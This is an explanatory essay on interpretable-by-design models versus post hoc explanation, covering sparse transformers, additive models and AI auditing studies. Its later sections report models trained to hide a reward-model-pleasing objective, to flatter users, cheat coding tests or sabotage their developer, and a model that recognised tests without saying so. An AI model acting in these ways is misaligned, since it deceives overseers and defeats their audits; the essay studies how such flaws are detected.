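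Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged part of the problem, writing that their circuits would not fully pass *causal scrubbing*. In this stricter test, a supposedly irrelevant node must be replaceable by any value it takes on other text, not just by its average. In the discussion under Drori's post, one commenter was surprised that setting nodes to zero gave smaller circuits, because they had generally found the opposite. Another proposed letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to switch back on, so that a circuit would pass only if it worked in the worst case.

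The bracket rule holds up better than a circuit that has passed only pruning tests, because the predicted errors appeared in the complete model.

Sheng and Fu (2026) raise a related problem in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters on short logic proofs, holding from 0% to 90% of the weights at zero. The models with 90% zeros still had about 42 million other weights, but they learned only a narrow set of proofs. Sheng and Fu then extracted circuits from a dense model and one with 75% zeros, using problems that both could solve. Groups of connections in the two circuits overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than by chance. The lists of the ten most important attention heads overlapped much more when the program always broke ties between equally ranked heads the same way, but the overlap fell sharply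 when it broke ties at random.

Some of Sheng and Fu's circuits did predict behaviour correctly. A proof of "(p and q) or r" combines two simpler steps, and its circuit had components that the circuits for the simple steps lacked. When they disabled those components in a sparse model, accuracy fell on the combined proofs but stayed mostly intact on the simple ones.

### Reading one weight at a time

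A circuit describes one task, which the reader has to choose first, whereas an additive model's curves apply to every patient. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked for a similarly general description of transformers by examining when each weight matters across the whole range of training text.

They set one weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and writes up to 100 candidate descriptions as short programs, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". The researchers then switch the weight back on only where a description applies and measure how much of the damage this repairs:

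recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight on only there − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

They also switch the weight on only where the description doesn't apply, and call the resulting recovery the inverse. The description's score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse. Suppose the original loss is 2.3400 and removing the weight raises it to 2.3410. If the loss is 2.3401 with the weight on only where the description applies, the recovery is 0.9. If it is 2.3409 with the weight on everywhere else, the inverse is 0.1, and the score is 0.9. A weight passes if its description scores at least 0.75 and covers no more than half of all tokens. Without the limit on coverage, the description "always" would get a perfect score for any weight.

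The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed. In the strictest test, a weight's average score over ten new text samples had to pass reliably.

| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
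| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, and its advantage grows as the test gets stricter. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference abstract of the same study, reports 17–35% for the sparse models, which matches the result of the test on one new sample. By the strictest test, at most 15% of the nonzero weights have a reliable description. Among the weights with the largest effects, about a quarter do.

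Some failures come from limits on what the descriptions can refer to. For example, one weight helps stop the model from closing a string too early. No description based on the current token alone could explain it, and the best one scored −0.98. When descriptions could also refer to the previous eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83. Descriptions still can't refer to meaning, such as whether a phrase is about a person.

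Reading individual weights can also correct a label for a whole neuron. One neuron in the code model has nine input weights that respond to different things, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. The label "detects digits" would seem natural because the neuron responds mainly to numbers, but it would hide these differences.

A reader can learn from these descriptions when a weight matters, but not what it contributes. A description like "active on female names" could fit part of a grammatical rule or part of a harmful stereotype. One of Drori's sparse models has about 1.3 million nonzero weights, so a person who spent a minute on each would need more than ten years of full-time work. A program would have to do most of the reading. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report no harmful rule found this way.

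Dense models may also be less tangled than the table suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that ordinary neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as features from sparse autoencoders, a common post hoc tool. They examined neurons instead of single weights, so the two results don't conflict.

### Bridges to ordinary models

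Because sparse models need so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They train the sparse model alongside *bridges*, which translate between the two models' internal states before each attention or neuron step. Each bridge has an encoder that turns the dense model's state into the sparse model's, and a decoder that turns it back.

Training rewards accurate translation between the two models. It also runs hybrids that start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, and penalises differences between their predictions and the dense model's. A four-layer model has eight steps, each of which could come from either model, giving 2⁸, or 256, possible combinations, but training covers only the hybrids that switch once.

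The researchers tested the bridges with two edits in four-layer models. In the first, they gave the dense model a string that began with a double quote. They changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to look like a single quote and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. In the second, the dense model read "return True", which should be followed by a new line. They edited a channel to resemble "while True", which should be followed by a colon. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply than the probability of a single quote had.

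These edits show that the two models represent some of the same information in ways that a bridge can translate, but not that the dense model closes strings by the same steps as the sparse one. A sparse model bridged to a dense model is also a kind of post hoc explanation of it, and could be wrong in the same way as other post hoc explanations. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary, and suggest training bridged models for narrow but important behaviours such as deception or refusal.

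OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) lists two ways to address the inefficiency of training sparse models: extracting sparse circuits from dense models, and finding more efficient ways to train readable models. It also reports that large parts of the sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted.

### Other readable architectures

A *mixture of experts* replaces the neurons in a layer with many small networks, and a router picks a few of them for each token. If each expert handled a single subject, a reader could see which subjects the model was using. Monet, a 2024 design by Park and colleagues, has 262,144 experts per layer, and its largest version has 4.1 billion parameters, far more than the weight-sparse models and about half as many as Steerling-8B. However, an expert's label only describes the kind of text that activates it, so a reader can't tell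 from the label how the expert computes its output. Gao and colleagues would like to combine experts with sparse weights, partly to reduce the computation required.

Anthropic's *softmax linear units* (2022) replace the usual activation function with one that makes strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones. More neurons then each respond to a single recognisable concept, without making the model's predictions worse. Anthropic tested this in models of up to 64 layers and suspected that the change also hid some other concepts.

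Bilinear layers remove the curve altogether. Each output is a weighted sum of products of two inputs:

y = Σ bᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ

This resembles the pair terms of an additive model, and anyone can calculate the weights bᵢⱼ exactly. But with 2,048 channels, each output has about 2.1 million of these weights, and a second layer multiplies the products together again. Pearce and colleagues (2024) tested such layers in image classifiers and small language models.

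Tracr (2023) translates a short program written by a person into a transformer's weights, so the model's builders know exactly what each part does. The model learns nothing from data, so it can't reveal a flawed rule in the data, but researchers can use it to check whether their tools recover a known circuit. Friedman and colleagues (2023) instead trained small transformers on examples, under restrictions that let a computer convert the trained models into readable programs.

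## Could interpretable design replace explaining capable models after training?

Almost none of the language models people use are designed to be interpretable, so researchers rely on post hoc methods to understand them. Rudin thinks this is the wrong approach for high-stakes decisions, and her main argument applies to any post hoc method that imitates a model.

### Must a post hoc explanation be wrong?

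Rudin argues that a perfect explanation could replace its black box, so if the black box is too complicated to read, any readable explanation must differ from it on some inputs. An explanation that agrees with its model 90% of the time is wrong for one input in ten. A user who can't tell which inputs those are can't fully trust the explanation or the model.

The logic is sound, and the disagreements between an explanation and a black box may not be spread evenly. If the model applies a harmful rule to 1% of patients, an explanation could match its predictions for the other 99% and leave that rule out.

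Even an explanation that gives the same outputs as a model may compute them differently. Rudin's example is an analysis of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica, which built a linear model of the COMPAS scores. Race had an effect after the model accounted for age and criminal history, so ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and age and criminal history are correlated with race. A linear model can therefore show an effect of race because it can't fit the nonlinear effects of the other two variables. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race at all, beyond these correlations.

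Still, a partial explanation can reveal a flaw. One confirmed case is enough to show that a model is flawed, whereas showing that it is safe requires knowing what it does everywhere. If an explanation suggests that a model rates patients with asthma as lower risk, a hospital can enter the same patient with and without asthma and compare the predictions. Rudin accepts something close to this when discussing a neural network for X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which describes the equipment and not the patient. Rudin writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed the problem.

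Rudin's argument also applies to summaries of readable models. For one patient, a summary of the readmission model's 4,456 terms by its top six left out about two thirds of the increase in risk. The survey of interpretable language models by Gao and colleagues counts a design as interpretable if its readable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. This lets a reader start from parts the model actually uses, but a short description of 100,000 such parts can be as wrong as any other summary.

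### Imitating a black box with an additive model

In *Distill-and-Compare* (2018), Tan, Caruana and colleagues used interpretable models to explain a black box after training. They train one additive model to imitate the black box's scores and another to predict actual outcomes, then compare the two models' curves for each feature. If the curve for age is steeper in the imitation, the black box probably exaggerates the effect of age. The method needs only the scores and the features, so it works on secret commercial models. A statistical test checks whether the data lack a feature that the black box used, and it suggested that ProPublica's COMPAS data lacked at least one.

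Liu and Yang's audit of stroke models shows how closely such imitations can match the original models, as measured by R², where 1 is a perfect match. They fitted a 42-term additive model with two pair terms to each audited model. GPT-6 Astra also wrote an imitation of each audited model from queries alone, typically with 128 terms.

| Audited model | AUC for death, original model | Match, 42 terms | Match, GPT-6 Astra |
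|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.794 | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| EBM | 0.794 | 0.973 | 0.990 |
| Boosted trees | 0.792 | 0.948 | 0.977 |
| Neural network | 0.789 | 0.925 | 0.941 |

For the neural networks, the 42-term imitation was off by an average of 0.30 in log-odds, enough to turn a 10% risk into 13%. Liu and Yang say the longer imitations are descriptions to test and that a clinician couldn't read one at a glance.

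An imitation can also match a black box closely but miss a rare rule. Suppose the black box's log-odds have a variance of 1, and one of its rules subtracts 1 from the log-odds of one patient in 200. An imitation that misses this rule completely can still have an R² of 0.995. An additive imitation also can't show a pattern that depends on three features at once.

Comparing the two curves would not reveal confounding by treatment. In hospital data, asthma looks protective both in the black box's scores and in the actual deaths, so the curves would agree, and a reader would have to notice that both were wrong for triage. The comparison should work better when the black box was trained on the wrong target. For instance, if the second model predicted illness, the comparison could expose an algorithm that predicts cost.

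The AUCs in the table support Rudin more than they support imitation. Logistic regression predicted death at least as well as the neural network, so a hospital would gain nothing from using the network and then building a second model to explain it.

### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers on data with planted shortcuts. One classifier estimated bone age from hand X-rays, and they put a hospital tag on the training images of children who had not reached puberty. Other classifiers learned from images with stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a classifier relied on its shortcut, they added the shortcut to images of other classes. They called the classifier flawed if more than 85% of its predictions switched to the class that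 had the shortcut in training, and normal if fewer than 10% did.

The researchers tested three kinds of explanation: heat maps of influential pixels, scores for how much a prediction depends on concepts that the user supplies, and lists of influential training images. Heat maps usually marked the tag or the stripes when the researchers knew about the shortcut and chose images that contained it. But the maps also tended to mark the tag in normal classifiers, which ignored it. Blur was hard to detect even for researchers who were looking for it. When the list of concepts didn't include the shortcut, a statistical test couldn't distinguish the concept scores of flawed classifiers from those of normal ones.

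The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The table gives the median ratings for flawed classifiers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

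Only the people who knew about possible shortcuts and had concept scores rejected the flawed classifiers. Explanations lowered the ratings from people who hadn't been warned, but only to neutral, which would not keep a bad model out of a hospital. The lists of training images lowered ratings just as much for normal classifiers as for flawed ones.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and argues that some post hoc explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all. Adebayo and colleagues didn't test an inherently interpretable model, so their results can't show that one would have done better. Adebayo is now chief executive of Guide Labs, and so has a commercial interest in post hoc methods failing.

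### The search for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could find a flaw in a much more capable model. Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. One such bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases. It began to exploit the other five too, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. Finally, the researchers trained it to hide this aim.

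Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model. Some could use sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many separate features.

| Team | Access | How it found the objective | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | A feature for reward-model bias became active on a suspicious prompt | 1.5 |
| 2 | Same as team 1 | Catalogued odd behaviours, then found such a feature | 31 |
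| 3 | Weights and training data, no sparse autoencoders | Wrote the start of the model's answers to draw out secrets, then searched the data | 10 |
| 4 | Chat access only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

All three successful teams found the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the training texts they received. Team 3 never used the model's weights. Marks and colleagues also found that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning could have replaced the sparse autoencoders team 1 used. The experiment is therefore better evidence for giving auditors access to training data than for letting them look inside a model, and a developer can provide the data whatever kind of model it builds.

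The hours are a poor measure of which tool is best because there were only four teams, and they differed in size and skill. The game was also unusually easy in one respect, because the documents stated the secret outright. If a model had learned a flawed rule from millions of ordinary texts, there would be no document stating it.

### Audits in 2026

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent in *AuditBench* so they could repeat the test many times. They made 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. Their agent, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, could name ten suspected behaviours at the end of each attempt. With ordinary chat alone, it found the right behaviour in 35.5% of attempts.

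The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0% without examining the model's internals. It had a second language model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue. Tools that read or changed internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on the models with the stronger training against confessing. On the hardest group, no tool of either kind added more than 2.1 points.

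In one case, sparse autoencoders raised the agent's success at finding a bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 attempts to 8 of 16, but two of the tools that only sampled text reached 15 of 16. In another case, the autoencoders showed features related to programming competitions in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent still didn't identify the problem. Like the human readers of additive models, the agent had more trouble drawing the right conclusion from the evidence than getting the evidence.

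In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) used simpler flaws that they could score exactly. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions according to hidden decision trees. An auditing program received ten of each model's decisions, with or without a tool's output, and predicted others. When the models gave true reasons for their decisions, asking for those reasons worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they gave false reasons or none, tools that measure how sensitive a decision is to each input added 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

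Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any such tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

Here *I* is the information, in nats, that the tool provides about a decision beyond the examples and the model's own stated reasons. A fair coin flip carries 0.69 nats, and a gain of 5 points requires an *I* of at least 0.005. If a tool only repeats what the auditor could learn by asking the model, *I* and the gain are both zero, however detailed the tool's output looks.

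An audit can also succeed on behaviour alone. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent tested the five models in about 2,100 conversations, and a researcher then had two hours to review the results. The researcher classified all five correctly, though none of the saboteurs had learned to hide. The agent's own reports exposed only one saboteur, because clear evidence against the other two got lost in its summaries.

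These flaws were all planted, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that a tool's success on planted flaws may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. The best example of a tool finding natural behaviour is in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One language model describes another's internal activity in words, and a third tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. Anthropic used this method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the model sometimes treated a conversation as a test without saying so. The training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

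Auditing agents with this tool also did better than agents without it on a deliberately misaligned model, and they could succeed without the model's training data. These results make post hoc tools look more useful than they did in the earlier audits.

### Has anyone compared the two approaches?

None of these audits included a language model that was interpretable by design, and nobody seems to have compared the two approaches on equally capable language models. In a fair test, researchers would train an ordinary model and one with named concepts or sparse weights on the same data, with the same planted flaw. Equally skilled auditors would then spend the same number of hours on each.

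Detection rates from separate studies can't replace this test, because the studies used different flaws, readers and hints. Data scientists with small tabular models noticed about a quarter of the planted data errors, while the agent in *AuditBench* found between a third and three fifths of the hidden behaviours with most tools. Liu and Yang planted the same kinds of flaw in readable models and black boxes, but they tested querying the models rather than reading them.

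The hidden rules in *Pando* show most clearly what readable design could offer. They were decision trees with at most 15 forks, so a person could read one in a minute or two. Once a language model had learned the same rule, an advanced auditing program struggled to recover it. There is no good reason to put a rule in a language model if a small tree can do the task, but language models are useful mainly for tasks too complex for one.

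### Could readable language models catch up?

No language model built to be interpretable has shown abilities close to those of the leading models. Steerling-8B, the largest model in this comparison, solves 44% of the problems in a school maths test. Other companies' models had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Adebayo (2024) acknowledges in *Interpretable Intelligence*, a Guide Labs essay updated in March 2026. GPT-6 Astra, a leading model of late 2026, wrote and ran its own code to audit the stroke models, typically finishing in 16 minutes.

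Guide Labs argues that the gap comes from scale. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that ability and interpretability both improved over a thousandfold range of computing power, and the company says Steerling-8B performs within range of models trained on two to seven times more data. These results are a reason to try a larger version, but the experiments used far less computing power than leading developers use, and a bigger model would still have dozens of unreadable layers before its concepts.

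Weight-sparse transformers have readable layers but cost too much to replace leading models. In a post about the work of Gao and colleagues, the lead researcher says the main goal is a moderate-sized model that people understand completely and can use to develop a general theory of how such models think. A reader asked how the method would scale to circuits for a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons. The question also matters for safety, because the hidden objective in the 2025 audit was a goal of this kind.

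For narrow decisions based on tables, the main obstacle to using interpretable models is often commercial. Rudin points out that COMPAS would be readable if its owner published it, since experts designed its formula by hand. A company can charge for a secret formula, but would struggle to sell an equally accurate rule list that anyone can use for free. The company also doesn't bear the harm if a mistyped answer raises someone's score and leads to extra years in prison. If staff mistype 1% of the 130 or so inputs, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

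Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require developers to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Either rule would make sense for the stroke models, where the interpretable alternative is at least as good. Neither would do much about general-purpose chatbots, because no interpretable model comes close to matching their performance. Regulators would also have to choose the measure of accuracy carefully, since a pneumonia model scores better on the usual measure if it learns the asthma rule.

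Partial replacement therefore looks realistic. A hospital can use an additive model for triage and an ordinary language model to draft letters. It could also use a capable model to help build the additive one, then rely only on the additive model for predictions. A fully understood reference model would be useful to researchers even if nobody used it as a chatbot, though their findings might not hold for much larger models.

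### Design, explanation or outcomes?

Adebayo argues for starting with design because nothing in ordinary training makes a model's internal structure readable to people. Popular heat-map methods still produce plausible pictures after a network's last layer is replaced with random numbers. Sparse autoencoders with random components match properly trained ones on several standard tests. A tool that gives similar results for a working model and a broken one can't be describing what the model learned.

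*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) adds evidence against a common assumption in post hoc research that each concept corresponds to one direction in a model's internal activity. Hewitt found a single direction that pushed a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. Two other directions each produced one task, but their sum produced a third, unrelated task. But Hewitt proposes stricter testing of post hoc tools rather than a new kind of model.

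Researchers who study ordinary models can reply that these are the models people use, so someone has to examine them now. These models may also be easier to interpret than they look. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that individual neurons in ordinary language models are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. These researchers work for Goodfire, an interpretability company, so both sides of this debate have a commercial interest. The finding about Claude Opus 4.6 is the strongest argument for explaining models after training, because it concerned a leading model and nobody had planted the behaviour.

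Some philosophers think both camps put too much weight on interpretability. Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has always relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and were right to, because they had good evidence that it was effective. Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that the idea of interpretability is unclear, and that people who ask for it usually want something else, such as accuracy or fairness, which they can often check directly.

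Evidence from medicine partly supports relying on monitoring and testing to find flaws. Monitoring showed that liver patients with cancer were missing out on transplants, and health records exposed the flaw in the algorithm that predicted cost. A large trial could also catch a term that has the right sign but is too weak, which someone reading the model would probably accept.

Patient outcomes reveal a flaw only after it has hurt someone, and a small group's extra deaths can be too few to notice in the total. Suppose a trial sends 1,000 patients home on a model's advice, and 50 of them have a condition that raises their risk of death at home from 2% to 6%. The condition would cause about two extra deaths on average, and chance alone would often change the total by more than that. A doctor who saw the model subtract risk for that condition might object before the trial began.

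Trials are also less reliable for language models than for drugs, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards. The evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised tests without saying so came from its internal activity, which an ordinary trial would not examine. Monitoring after release would help if someone can recognise the harm when it happens.
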